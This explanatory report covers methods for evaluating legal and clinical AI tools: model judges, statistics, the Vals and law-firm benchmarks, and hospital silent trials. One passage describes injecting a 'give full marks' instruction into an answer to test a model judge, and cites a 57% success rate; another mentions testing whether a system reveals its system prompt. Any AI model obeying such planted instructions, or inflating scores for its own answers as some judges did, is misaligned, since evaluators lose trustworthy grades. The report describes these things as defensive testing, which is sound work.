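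Repeated runs show how consistent a tool is, but they add less information about its average accuracy than new questions do. Three runs of 200 questions produce 600 answers. If results on the same question have a correlation of 0.8 between runs, those answers carry about as much information as:

600 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 231 different questions

New questions are more informative than another run, but at four hours each they take far more work. A reasonable compromise is to run the whole set once and a random 40 questions five times. The firm should decide in advance that the first run counts towards the score, so that nobody can pick the best run later.

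### Marking blind and settling disagreements

Markers should not know which tool wrote an answer, since some may already have a favourite. The firm can remove product names, put all the answers in the same format and shuffle them. Citation styles may still give a tool away, so the firm should ask the markers to guess which tool wrote each answer. With two tools, they will be right about half the time if the blinding has worked. Blind marking also hides useful features, such as links that speed up checking, so the firm has to assess those separately.

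One marker is rarely enough. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 means perfectly consistent, and the group's average had a reliability of 0.96. Markers should work separately, because people who have seen an earlier grade tend to move towards it.

When the markers disagree, a third lawyer can decide. Letting the two discuss the answer is quicker and may expose a misreading, but the more senior lawyer may simply prevail. If one marker is stricter on nearly everything, the two are using different standards, but if they disagree mostly on a few questions, the rubric for those questions is probably unclear.

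Some disagreements between markers have no right resolution, as Guha argues in *LegalBench2* (2026). The firm could report its results with and without the contested questions. If leaving them out changes the winner, the result depends as much on the markers' tastes as on the tools.

Long answers are a particular problem because they have more chances to hit the points on a rubric. Zuva gives the example of a long contract summary that covers every point and scores higher than a shorter one that a company lawyer could paste straight into an email. Longer answers may be better, so a link between length and marks does not prove bias. For a clearer check, the firm can add a true but irrelevant paragraph to 20 answers and have different markers mark the two versions. If the padded versions score higher, it can set a word limit or deduct points for irrelevant material.

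### Choosing the better of two answers

Markers can choose the better of two answers instead of giving each one points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause. A model wrote answers to each task at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers made 1,530 choices between two answers and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

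The side-by-side choices recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.91 for the choices and 0.15 for the rubric scores. Individual choices matched the intended order only 67% of the time, but combining many of them averaged out the mistakes.

The researchers created the quality levels by changing the model's instructions, so the differences may have been easier to notice from an overall impression than with a checklist. The rubrics came from the vendor Harvey, which employs one of the authors. Choosing the better of two answers also doesn't show whether either is safe to use. A firm choosing between two drafting tools could compare their answers side by side for style and persuasiveness, and use a rubric to check for errors that would harm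 a client.

### Marking with a model

A model judge can mark thousands of answers in an afternoon for much less than lawyers would cost, and can mark again whenever the vendor updates the tool. But it may repeat the same kind of mistake, and adding questions will not average that out.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine model judges with ten physicians. Five language models answered 3,800 medical questions. The judges marked every answer, while all ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions and divided the rest among themselves. Both the judges and the physicians could see a reference answer.

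The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two markers each pass 90% of answers and agree on 90%. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. To compare the judges with a single doctor, the researchers measured each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine, which averaged 0.71. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority. The weakest, a small open model, had a kappa of 0.33.

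The best judge was therefore about as close to the majority as one physician was. But four of the five models that marked their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. The judges also rarely declined to mark an answer. The typical physician declined to mark about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% to the hardest, while the two judges that agreed most with the physicians never declined. The questions came from flashcards with short answers, so the results may not carry over to a long treatment plan.

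Results in law and finance are similar. In *PRBench* (2025), two of the judges agreed with individual experts at a kappa of about 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. Many studies make a less fair comparison because they measure the judge against the majority view of several experts, which is less erratic than one person's and so easier to agree with. Drozdov and colleagues, for example, found that their judge agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of rubric points, while the attorneys agreed with each other on 83%.

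LLM judges can also be far too lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to judgments that other models had written for a Polish professional exam, although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. According to Nagl, the examining committee had given them between 8 and 37. Judges newer than GPT-4o can have a milder form of the problem. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four judges it tested were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers.

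Using several judges helps only sometimes. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with experts by up to 0.15 on a scale similar to kappa. The best five-judge panel that Philipp and colleagues assembled did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

### Checking the judge

A judge can agree with the experts on most answers and still be biased enough to decide the test. Suppose two tools each get 80 of 100 questions right. The judge passes ten of Tool A's wrong answers but makes no other mistakes. It agrees with the experts on 95% of the 200 answers, but it gives Tool A 90% and Tool B 80%.

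The firm therefore needs to check the judge separately on each tool. It could draw 100 judged points from each tool's answers, have lawyers mark them without seeing the judge's marks, and count the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) found 95.4% agreement on 3,864 points, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points either way. But all the answers came from one model, so the result cannot show whether the judge would treat two models equally.

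A firm should also check its judge separately on each kind of point. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. If the firm's judge reliably spots missing citations but often passes bad arguments, lawyers should mark the arguments.

A judge's agreement rate also depends on which expert marks it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Anyone reading a vendor's claim about its judge should ask which of these measures the vendor used.

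The firm can also test the judge with answers whose correct marks it already knows. Nagl suggests a blank answer and a copy of the question, which should both score near zero, and an answer with an invented source, which should earn no extra marks for that source. The firm can also include an answer that contains an instruction to give it full marks. In one study cited by Nagl, such instructions worked 57% of the time on average. The firm should repeat these checks whenever the judge's model changes, because an update can make the judge stricter or more lenient.

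### How many questions are enough

Even when a test is marked perfectly, its result depends on which questions it includes. If a tool hallucinates in 8 of 200 answers, the measured rate is 4%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%. If the firm repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

The usual textbook formula for the interval is:

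p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of answers. For 8 out of 200, the formula gives a range of 1.3% to 6.7%. It works poorly when errors are rare, so Philipp and colleagues used a better one, the Wilson interval, for their accuracy figures. For 8 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 2.0% to 7.7%.

A test that finds no serious errors in 100 cases cannot rule out a true error rate near 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 100 independent cases is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. A hospital that processed 10,000 notes a year at that rate would have about 300 serious errors. To rule out a rate above 1% with about 95% confidence, it would need to test about 300 cases and find no serious errors.

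Precision improves slowly as questions are added. For a tool that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 questions, 8 with 100 and 5.5 with 200. Thomson Reuters (2025) advised that about 100 questions are enough for a general impression, but that anyone comparing systems should continue until the result stabilises. However, a firm that checks after every batch and stops as soon as one tool looks better will too often find a difference that isn't real. Fixing the number of questions in advance avoids this.

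The calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the firm takes ten questions from each of 20 matters, the 200 questions contain less information than 200 questions from separate matters would. The intervals also account only for chance in which questions were selected, not for wrong reference answers or biased markers.

### Comparing two tools

Suppose both tools answer the same 200 questions, with these results:

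| | Tool B right | Tool B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A right | 126 | 24 |
| Tool A wrong | 12 | 38 |

Tool A scores 75% and Tool B 69%, a gap of six points. On 164 of the 200 questions, both tools were right or both were wrong, so those questions do not show which tool is better. Of the other 36, only Tool A was right on 24 and only Tool B was right on 12.

If the tools were equally good, each of the 36 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would happen about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). The six-point gap could therefore be due to chance. The 7% is not the probability that the tools are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are.

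Comparing the tools question by question also makes better use of the data. If the firm had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, p would have been about 0.18. Even with this paired comparison, the firm would need about 390 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. A firm with only 200 questions might reasonably choose the cheaper tool, or the one that makes fewer serious errors.

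### A trial with law students

A tool's score on its own does not show how well lawyers will work with it. In a made-up example from Zuva, one contract review tool extracts 82% of terms correctly and another extracts 76%, but the second makes its answers easier to check, and lawyers using it finish sooner and make fewer mistakes. To find this out, a firm has to test people with and without the tool.

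*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work. In it, 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan were given six tasks, including a client email, a legal memo and a non-disclosure agreement. They used no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or Vincent AI, a legal research tool from vLex. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which worked through a problem before answering but had no legal database. Vincent combined an older model, GPT-4o, with a search of legal sources. Both systems have since been superseded.

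Each student did two tasks under each condition. According to the trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the researchers randomly divided the students into three groups that rotated through the conditions in different orders. Every task therefore had some students working under each condition, and an unusually good group could not benefit only one tool. Law professors marked the work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

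Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six tasks. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports gains of 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Neither improved the non-disclosure agreement. The students also finished five of the tasks faster, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and o1-preview also improved the analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed.

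The researchers found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI. The difference between 3 and 4 is too small to support vLex's promotional claim in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent hallucinates even less than humans. Even the difference between 11 and 4 is uncertain, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time if each hallucination were an independent event.

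The productivity figures also need careful reading. The final paper reports gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks, but it defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent, and the students timed themselves. By that measure, a student who writes a memo scoring 3 in 40 minutes is 50% more productive than one who takes two hours to write a memo scoring 6, even though a partner may have to rewrite the weaker memo.

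The vendors provided free access but no money, and the funding came from two law firms and the two law schools. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, after it had ended, so the registration protects less against selective reporting than one made beforehand. A firm that copies the design should write down its main measures before anyone starts work, and use its own lawyers instead of students.

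The results also depend on the generation of AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* covered a newer trial with about 100 students, in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. But the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reported that some stronger writers did worse after revising with AI. A firm should therefore look at its experienced lawyers' results separately, because a gain among juniors could hide a loss among experienced lawyers.

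### Testing in live work

A trial with set tasks leaves out much of what happens in an office. Lawyers may check the tool's output carefully when they know someone will mark their work, but less carefully when they are tired or facing a deadline. Some may stop using the tool altogether. Testing it in live work, as hospitals have done with software that writes up consultations, can reveal these problems.

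If the firm lets volunteers go first, it may mistake their enthusiasm or skill for the effect of the tool. It can avoid this by choosing at random which teams get the tool in the first three months and which get it later. It would then compare the two groups' hours, the corrections partners made to their work, and any errors that reached a client or a court.

Live work has no reference answers, so some mistakes will go unnoticed. The firm can have a lawyer review a random sample of finished work from both groups without knowing who used the tool. Clients also bear the risk of a bad tool, so it makes sense to test the tool alone first, then with lawyers doing set tasks, and to use it on live matters only if it has done well in both tests.

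## How law firms have tested legal AI

Law firms mostly do not publish their tests of AI products. Linklaters and its Australian alliance partner, Allens, have published benchmarks, but these score general chatbots rather than the legal products the firms buy. Vals AI ran two studies of legal products in 2025 with questions from law firms and published the results, which do not include some of the largest vendors.

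### Two firms' own benchmarks

Linklaters wrote 50 hard questions on English law, from ten areas of practice, for a benchmark it calls LinksAI. Each question would normally go to a specialist who qualified about two years earlier. Senior lawyers from the relevant area mark each answer out of 10, with up to 5 marks for substance, 3 for citations and 2 for clarity.

Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* reports two rounds of tests. In October 2023 the firm tested OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and Bard did best with 4.4 out of 10. In February 2025 Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0 and OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4. Linklaters reported that July that 20% of o1's answers were entirely or mostly wrong and 8% included invented citations. According to the BBC's *'Hopeless' to potentially handy*, the firm saw dangers in lawyers using the tools if they "don't already have a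 good idea of the answer".

Linklaters promised to test later models, but in July 2025 it still described the February round as its latest. Newer models have since replaced both models it tested, so the scores are now mainly useful as a record of how fast the technology improved.

Allens uses the same marking scheme for Australian law. Allens (2025) put 30 questions from ten practice areas to seven models, counting GPT-4o with and without web search as two. The firm asked each question three times, for a total of 630 answers, which 23 senior lawyers marked in April 2025. GPT-4o came first, just ahead of o1 and DeepSeek R1, but GPT-4o and o1 each averaged more than 8 out of 10 on only six of the 30 questions. Across all the models, 23% of answers cited no underlying case or statute, or made one up.

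Many answers also applied the law of the wrong country. Allens asked how a court would interpret a patent claim in light of advances in gene editing, and nearly every answer brought in the doctrine of equivalents, which is part of American and British patent law but not Australian. On one attempt, GPT-4o correctly noted that the doctrine does not apply in Australia, then claimed without a source that a Canadian case on it had influenced Australian courts. A test on American law would probably miss this weakness, because so much of the legal writing models learn from is American. The models also tended to confirm the user's assumptions instead of correcting them.

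Allens' scoring scheme penalises invented citations relatively lightly. A single fictitious case reduces the citation mark to 0, but the answer can still score 7 out of 10 overall from its marks for substance and clarity. Allens calls a model's performance on a question "high quality" if its three attempts average at least 8. A model that gives two perfect answers and one that relies on an invented case can therefore still qualify, with an average of 9. A firm that mainly fears embarrassment in court should fail any answer that cites an invented case.

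The Allens results have other weaknesses. The firm reused its 2024 questions to measure progress, but it had already put the 2024 report online, where the models could find it. Allens found no answers copied word for word. The published results also give two different averages for Gemini 1.5's citations, 1.19 and 0.64 out of 3. The same model got full marks, including 3 out of 3 for citations, for an answer about company directors that cited two sections of a statute but referred to court decisions without naming any.

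### The tests that firms do not publish

Allens also benchmarks legal products, including some of Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI, but left them out of its report because it wanted "to avoid drawing broad performance comparisons between general purpose products" and tools built for particular uses. In its test, Allens asks one question at a time with no follow-up, which may not show what a product with several guided steps can do.

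This is a good reason not to rank CoCounsel and ChatGPT in the same table, but it does not explain why Allens published no separate results for the legal products. Competition between firms is probably part of the explanation, since a rival would learn much less from a general chatbot's score than from a test of a product it might buy. A firm may also want to stay on good terms with a vendor whose product its lawyers use every day.

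Linklaters has described its internal tests of AI tools without giving the scores. Its data scientists built a platform that compares a tool's answers with reference answers written by hand at the firm. An AI model assesses whether the two mean the same thing, other measures check features such as length, and the platform returns "match" or "mismatch". Data scientists must run this test before adding a change to the firm's software, so they can catch changes that make a tool worse.

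Linklaters describes the platform as a faster way to test a new model than LinksAI, but the platform's verdict does not distinguish a wrong conclusion from a missing detail. The lawyers who mark LinksAI can make that distinction, but their marking is subjective and takes too long to do often.

### The Vals study of February 2025

By 2024, many firms were separately checking the same few products. Nikki Shaver, head of the research company Legaltech Hub, recalled in the company's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* that firms were "doing a ton of work to validate that these actually worked" before they could even consider what to use them for. Rayan Krishnan of Vals called the result "pilot fatigue" in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*. Both had an interest in their proposed solution, a shared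 test that Legaltech Hub helped Vals organise, but the duplication they described fits Guha and colleagues' finding that firms keep results private.

The law firms in the study included Reed Smith, Fisher Phillips, McDermott Will & Emery and Ogletree Deakins, along with four that stayed anonymous. They wrote more than 500 questions, with ideal answers, covering seven tasks. These included summarising documents, building a chronology, redlining (marking changes to a contract) and searching EDGAR, the American securities regulator's database of company filings. Some questions involved documents of 100 to 900 pages.

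Vals also tested how well lawyers did without AI. Cognia, a legal services company, found lawyers with the relevant skills and gave them the questions as ordinary client work, with two weeks to finish. The lawyers did not know they were a control group, so they had no reason to take more care than usual. Vals then marked all the answers with an AI system that checked each one against a list of required points. Marking by hand would have taken over 400 hours.

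These were the best results on each task in February 2025, from Vals and LawSites:

| Task | Best AI product | Its score | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | Harvey | 94.8% | 70.1% |
| Chronologies | Harvey | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Analysing court transcripts | Harvey | 77.8% | 53.7% |
| Summaries | CoCounsel | 77.2% | 50.3% |
| Extracting data | Harvey | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Redlining | Harvey | 65.0% | 79.7% |
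| EDGAR research | Oliver | 55.2% | 70.1% |

The AI products were 6 to 80 times as fast as the lawyers. Their lead on data extraction is uncertain because both scores have a margin of error of plus or minus 3.2 points, according to Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025). Vals AI's *Vincent AI* (2025) shows that vLex's Vincent AI did slightly worse than the lawyers on that task and scored only 53.6% on redlining.

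Averages across tasks are misleading, because each vendor chose which tasks to enter. LawSites reported that CoCounsel had the highest average in the study, 79.5% over four tasks. Harvey averaged 77.5% over six tasks, including redlining, where every product did badly. On the four tasks that both entered, Harvey averaged 80.6%, which was higher than CoCounsel's score.

Marking by required points favours long answers, and Vals later acknowledged that lawyers tend to write shorter, more direct ones, which probably lowered their scores. The lawyers' 50.3% for summaries therefore does not necessarily mean that half of what they wrote was wrong.

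The marking also gave vendors that wanted a better score a reason to make their products guess. Vals praised Vincent AI for refusing to answer when it lacked the data, but LawSites noted that the refusals lowered its score.

### The legal research study of October 2025

Vals AI originally included legal research in the February study, but moved it to a separate report, *VLAIR*, published on 16 October 2025. Six named firms, including Reed Smith, Paul Weiss and Paul Hastings, helped write 200 questions on American law. Vals tested three specialised tools from smaller vendors, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Including a general chatbot had been the most common request after the first study.

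Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers this time, without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people marked each answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources ("authoritativeness") for 40%, and whether a lawyer could send the answer to a colleague or client without changes ("appropriateness") for 10%.

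The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. Scott, in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, gives the average for each part:

| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| Lawyers | 71% | 68% | 60% |

The weights make it possible to see where the specialised tools gained their small lead over ChatGPT:

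Specialised tools: 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 76 + 0.1 × 70 = 77.4

ChatGPT: 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.1 × 67 = 74.7

Better sources account for 2.4 points of the specialised tools' 2.7-point lead over ChatGPT, and accuracy accounts for none. When Vals collected the answers in July 2025, a firm that only wanted correct answers would have had little reason to pay more for a specialised tool. But lawyers have to cite sources, and finding a proper source for a correct answer from ChatGPT takes time. ChatGPT did better than the specialised tools on sources only for questions about very recent information, probably because it searched the open web.

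Markers gave each answer 0 to 3 points, with 2 for a correct conclusion that had minor errors or omissions. The accuracy score is the percentage of possible points earned, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. A product that earned 2 points on every question would score 67%. A product that earned 3 points on two-thirds of the questions and was completely wrong on the rest would get the same score, but it would be far more dangerous to rely on.

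Vals AI reported that the lawyers scored lower on average than the AI products but received fewer zeros. A zero could mean a wrong answer or no answer, and a few of the products' zeros came from technical faults. Still, a firm worried mainly about serious errors might reasonably have preferred the lawyers' results.

The examples Vals published show how both the lawyers and the AI products lost marks. One question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised "sponsor" and "broker" as securities terms and scored 100%. The AI products, some of which treated it as a real estate question, scored between 3% and 80%. Another question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations. The products explained the rule and its exceptions and scored at least 80%.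 The lawyers gave the basic rule but did not properly explain the exceptions, and scored 18%.

All the products except ChatGPT did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The products and the lawyers all had trouble with the one question that covered all 50 states. Counsel Stack ran out of time, Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source, and ChatGPT and the lawyers answered correctly but with weak citations. One question is too few to rank the products on multi-state work, but the result fits the commercial survey tools' poor scores in the unemployment law study.

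Vals also accidentally tested whether the products would correct a user. One question cited the wrong jurisdiction's law. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the right law. Vals discovered the mistake too late to collect new answers, so it dropped the question. That was fair to the vendors, but a firm might well want to add twenty such questions to its own test.

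One pair of figures in the study is hard to reconcile with the rest. According to Vals, the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 percentage points on average, and where the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9. If those averages covered all the questions, the products' overall lead would be:

0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points

No product led by more than 9. The margins may cover only some of the questions, so firms should give more weight to the overall scores.

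### The vendors that left

Vals tests a product only if the vendor agrees, and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. In the February study, vendors could withdraw from a single task or the whole study after seeing their results. In return, Vals would make the withdrawal public, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking*.

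LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from all seven tasks after Vals had written the report, saying it had since released a major upgrade that made the results "out-of-date and inaccurate". Legal IT Insider predicted that people would take the withdrawal, rightly or wrongly, as a sign of poor scores. vLex withdrew from chronologies and Harvey from EDGAR research, where Oliver, made by the start-up Vecflow, was the "best" product only because no others were left.

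The October study covered even less of the market. LexisNexis and the vendors in the February study were all due to take part, but none appears in the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both told a reporter that they had not opted in, and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part and then withdrew before publication, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. These three companies run the largest AI legal research services. Vals noted that vendors had dropped out but did not name them, so readers had to learn their names from the trade press.

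Suppose five products score 82%, 78%, 74%, 66% and 60%, and the lawyers score 70%. The products average 72%, and two do worse than the lawyers. If the vendors of those two withdraw, the published average rises to 78%, and a journalist can truthfully write in a headline that every product beat the lawyers.

Nobody outside Vals and the vendors knows whether the withdrawals had this effect in 2025. The missing products may have done well, and a large company can have other reasons to withdraw. The withdrawals do not change the scores of the products that stayed, so a firm choosing between Alexi and Midpage could still use the October results. But the results cannot support a general claim that legal AI products do better legal research than lawyers, and a firm that uses Westlaw or Lexis cannot use them to judge its own tool.

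The alternative is to test without the vendor's agreement. Magesh and colleagues did this in 2024, but at first they could not get access to Westlaw's main AI tool. Krishnan argued that Vals needed permission to get full access and to use each product properly. He has a point, but permission combined with the right to withdraw gives the vendor a veto. A firm can avoid both limited access and a vendor veto by testing a product it already pays for, if its contract allows this.

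### The vendors' objections

Some vendors have complained that such tests are out of date by the time they appear. Vals collected the answers for its October study in the first three weeks of July, so the results were three months old. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) accepted the argument but pointed out that every vendor faced the same delay. An old score is still useful if it is dated, and a vendor that had improved its product could ask for a new test. According to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, Vals planned to automate more of the work so it could test more often, while keeping people involved in the marking.

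Vendors could also object that the method did not test everything they sell. Vals put each question to the products as a single prompt, nearly always through an API instead of the ordinary interface, and specified which body of law to search. Lawyers usually ask follow-up questions, and a specialised tool may have a separate function for a 50-state survey. Vals listed these limits itself. The method probably favoured ChatGPT, because its rivals charge partly for the features that the test left out, but all the vendors that stayed in the study had agreed to it.

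A vendor could also argue that the tasks suited another company's product. Vals replied to a similar concern in February that law firms had written the questions about work they wanted done, not work that AI tools do well. This is a reasonable answer, although most of the firms were large, and a small family law practice would have asked different questions. Artificial Lawyer suspected a simpler reason for the absences: a well-known company has more to lose than a start-up from coming second, even by one point.

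Artificial Lawyer criticised the October study's comparison with lawyers, noting that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak work, both of which they might have had in an ordinary firm. Tara Waters, who worked on the study with Vals, added that it did not test research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble. The study therefore does not show that a lawyer can safely file what these products write.

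Vals also disclosed that at least one participant in the October study was its customer. The blind human marking gives some protection against favouritism. But Vals asked each product every question at least three times and did not explain how it chose which answer to count. Outsiders would need to know this to repeat the test.

### Singapore's test of LawNet AI

The Singapore Academy of Law had a single system tested in depth instead of comparing it with others. The system, LawNet AI, answers legal questions on the Academy's research platform. The testing company Resaro examined it as part of the government's matching programme.

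Resaro focused on three risks. The system might give a wrong or incomplete answer, for example by leaving out an important qualification or making a claim its sources did not support. It might reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that control how the model behaves. It might also answer the same question differently from one day to the next, or change its answer because the question contained a typing error or was written in a different tone.

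To test for the last risk, Resaro repeated identical questions and also altered some with typos, synonyms, filler words and paraphrases meant to keep the meaning the same. Across the programme, it used artificially generated test cases, a model judge and checks by human experts, and summarised the results in a quality index. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes the stages behind the index. The tester first works out what "good" means for the system, then designs tests to measure it, and then reports the results in a form that different readers can use.

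Resaro found that general methods for generating test questions work badly in law. If software writes a question and reference answer from a 1995 judgment that a later court overruled, a system that gives the current law will lose marks. Small changes in wording can also change the right answer. For example, replacing "tenant" with "occupier" in a question about eviction can matter because someone who occupies a home without a tenancy often has fewer rights. A system that then changes its answer may be correct, so a legal expert needs to check the altered questions before anyone treats a changed answer as a fault.

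Resaro also concluded that it had to assess completeness, citations and faithfulness to the sources alongside correctness. Its summary gives these lessons but no scores, so a Singaporean lawyer cannot learn from it how often LawNet AI is wrong. The lessons are plausible and fit the American evidence, but they also support the case for the kind of custom testing that Resaro sells.

### Results from autumn 2026

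Vals has kept testing AI on legal work, but its newer results are for general models. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), updated on 1 October, ranks 149 models on a public set of legal reasoning tasks. Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, but its lead over third-placed Gemini 4 Argon was only 0.26 points, which is too small for a law firm to learn almost anything from.

The models scored lower on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), which has 262 expert-written questions on American immigration law. On 28 October, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 75.44%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.14%. Running Fable 5.1 cost $2.11 and took about seven minutes per question on average.

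In November, Vals and its investor NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on the legal help that people seek when they cannot afford a lawyer. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reported that the models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, a task on which they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. This weakness would matter to a legal aid office, but the large firms that wrote the questions for the 2025 studies would have had little reason to test for it.

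Singapore has also moved on to testing general models. In November, its government and the company Scale AI released a benchmark of 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law and tested 19 models on it. The benchmark measures whether a model can apply the law and whether it recognises that it lacks a fact it needs (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). Firms could test the products they buy in the same way.

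Vendors also publish their own tests. Harvey has several benchmarks, and Thomson Reuters has one called CoCounsel Bench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a review in which experienced attorneys assessed CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks from CoCounsel Bench. Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice-president responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, so this is still a vendor benchmark, even with skilled attorneys doing the assessment. A firm that wants an outside score for Harvey can check Vals's page on the product, but its figures date from 27 February 2025.

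## How hospitals test clinical AI

Hospitals test AI tools on their own patients and in their own workflows, which they call local validation. A careful hospital first runs the tool silently in the background, then lets a small group of staff use it, and monitors it for as long as it is in use. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out that a hospital need not keep moving towards more automation. Having a clinician review every output may be the right permanent arrangement for many tools.

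### The silent run

In a silent run, the tool receives live patient records and the hospital stores its predictions without showing them to staff. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted how long each child would stay, and the researchers compared its predictions with the actual lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. If the doctors had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned for a discharge on the fifth day, making the prediction come true.

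A silent run is also more realistic than a test on old records, because archived records include blood results that arrived hours after the tool would have had to make its prediction.

For a tool that predicts risk, Poursoltan and colleagues would measure how well it ranks patients and whether its percentages are accurate. Of every 100 patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20 should have the event. They would also compare the tool's results across groups of patients and count the alerts that staff would have received. If the tool writes text, the hospital can check its drafts for errors and omissions before anyone relies on them. The human answers used for comparison need checking too. In one study of AI that extracted quality measures from patient records, nearly half of the disagreements with human reviewers were the reviewers' mistakes.

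Test results can change how a hospital sets up a tool. An NHS service ran a chest X-ray system in "shadow mode", hidden from its radiologists, and used the findings to choose the settings and prepare the safety documents, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Such a rule would protect patients at hospitals that now skip silent trials, but a small hospital without data staff might have to give up useful tools.

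### From pilot to monitoring

A hospital needs a pilot to find out whether a tool helps patients, because nobody acts on the tool's output during a silent run. WakeMed, a health system in North Carolina, starts with small groups of "engaged clinicians", its chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review in *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* Enthusiasts are good at finding faults, but, as in a law firm's trial, their results may make the tool look better than it is.

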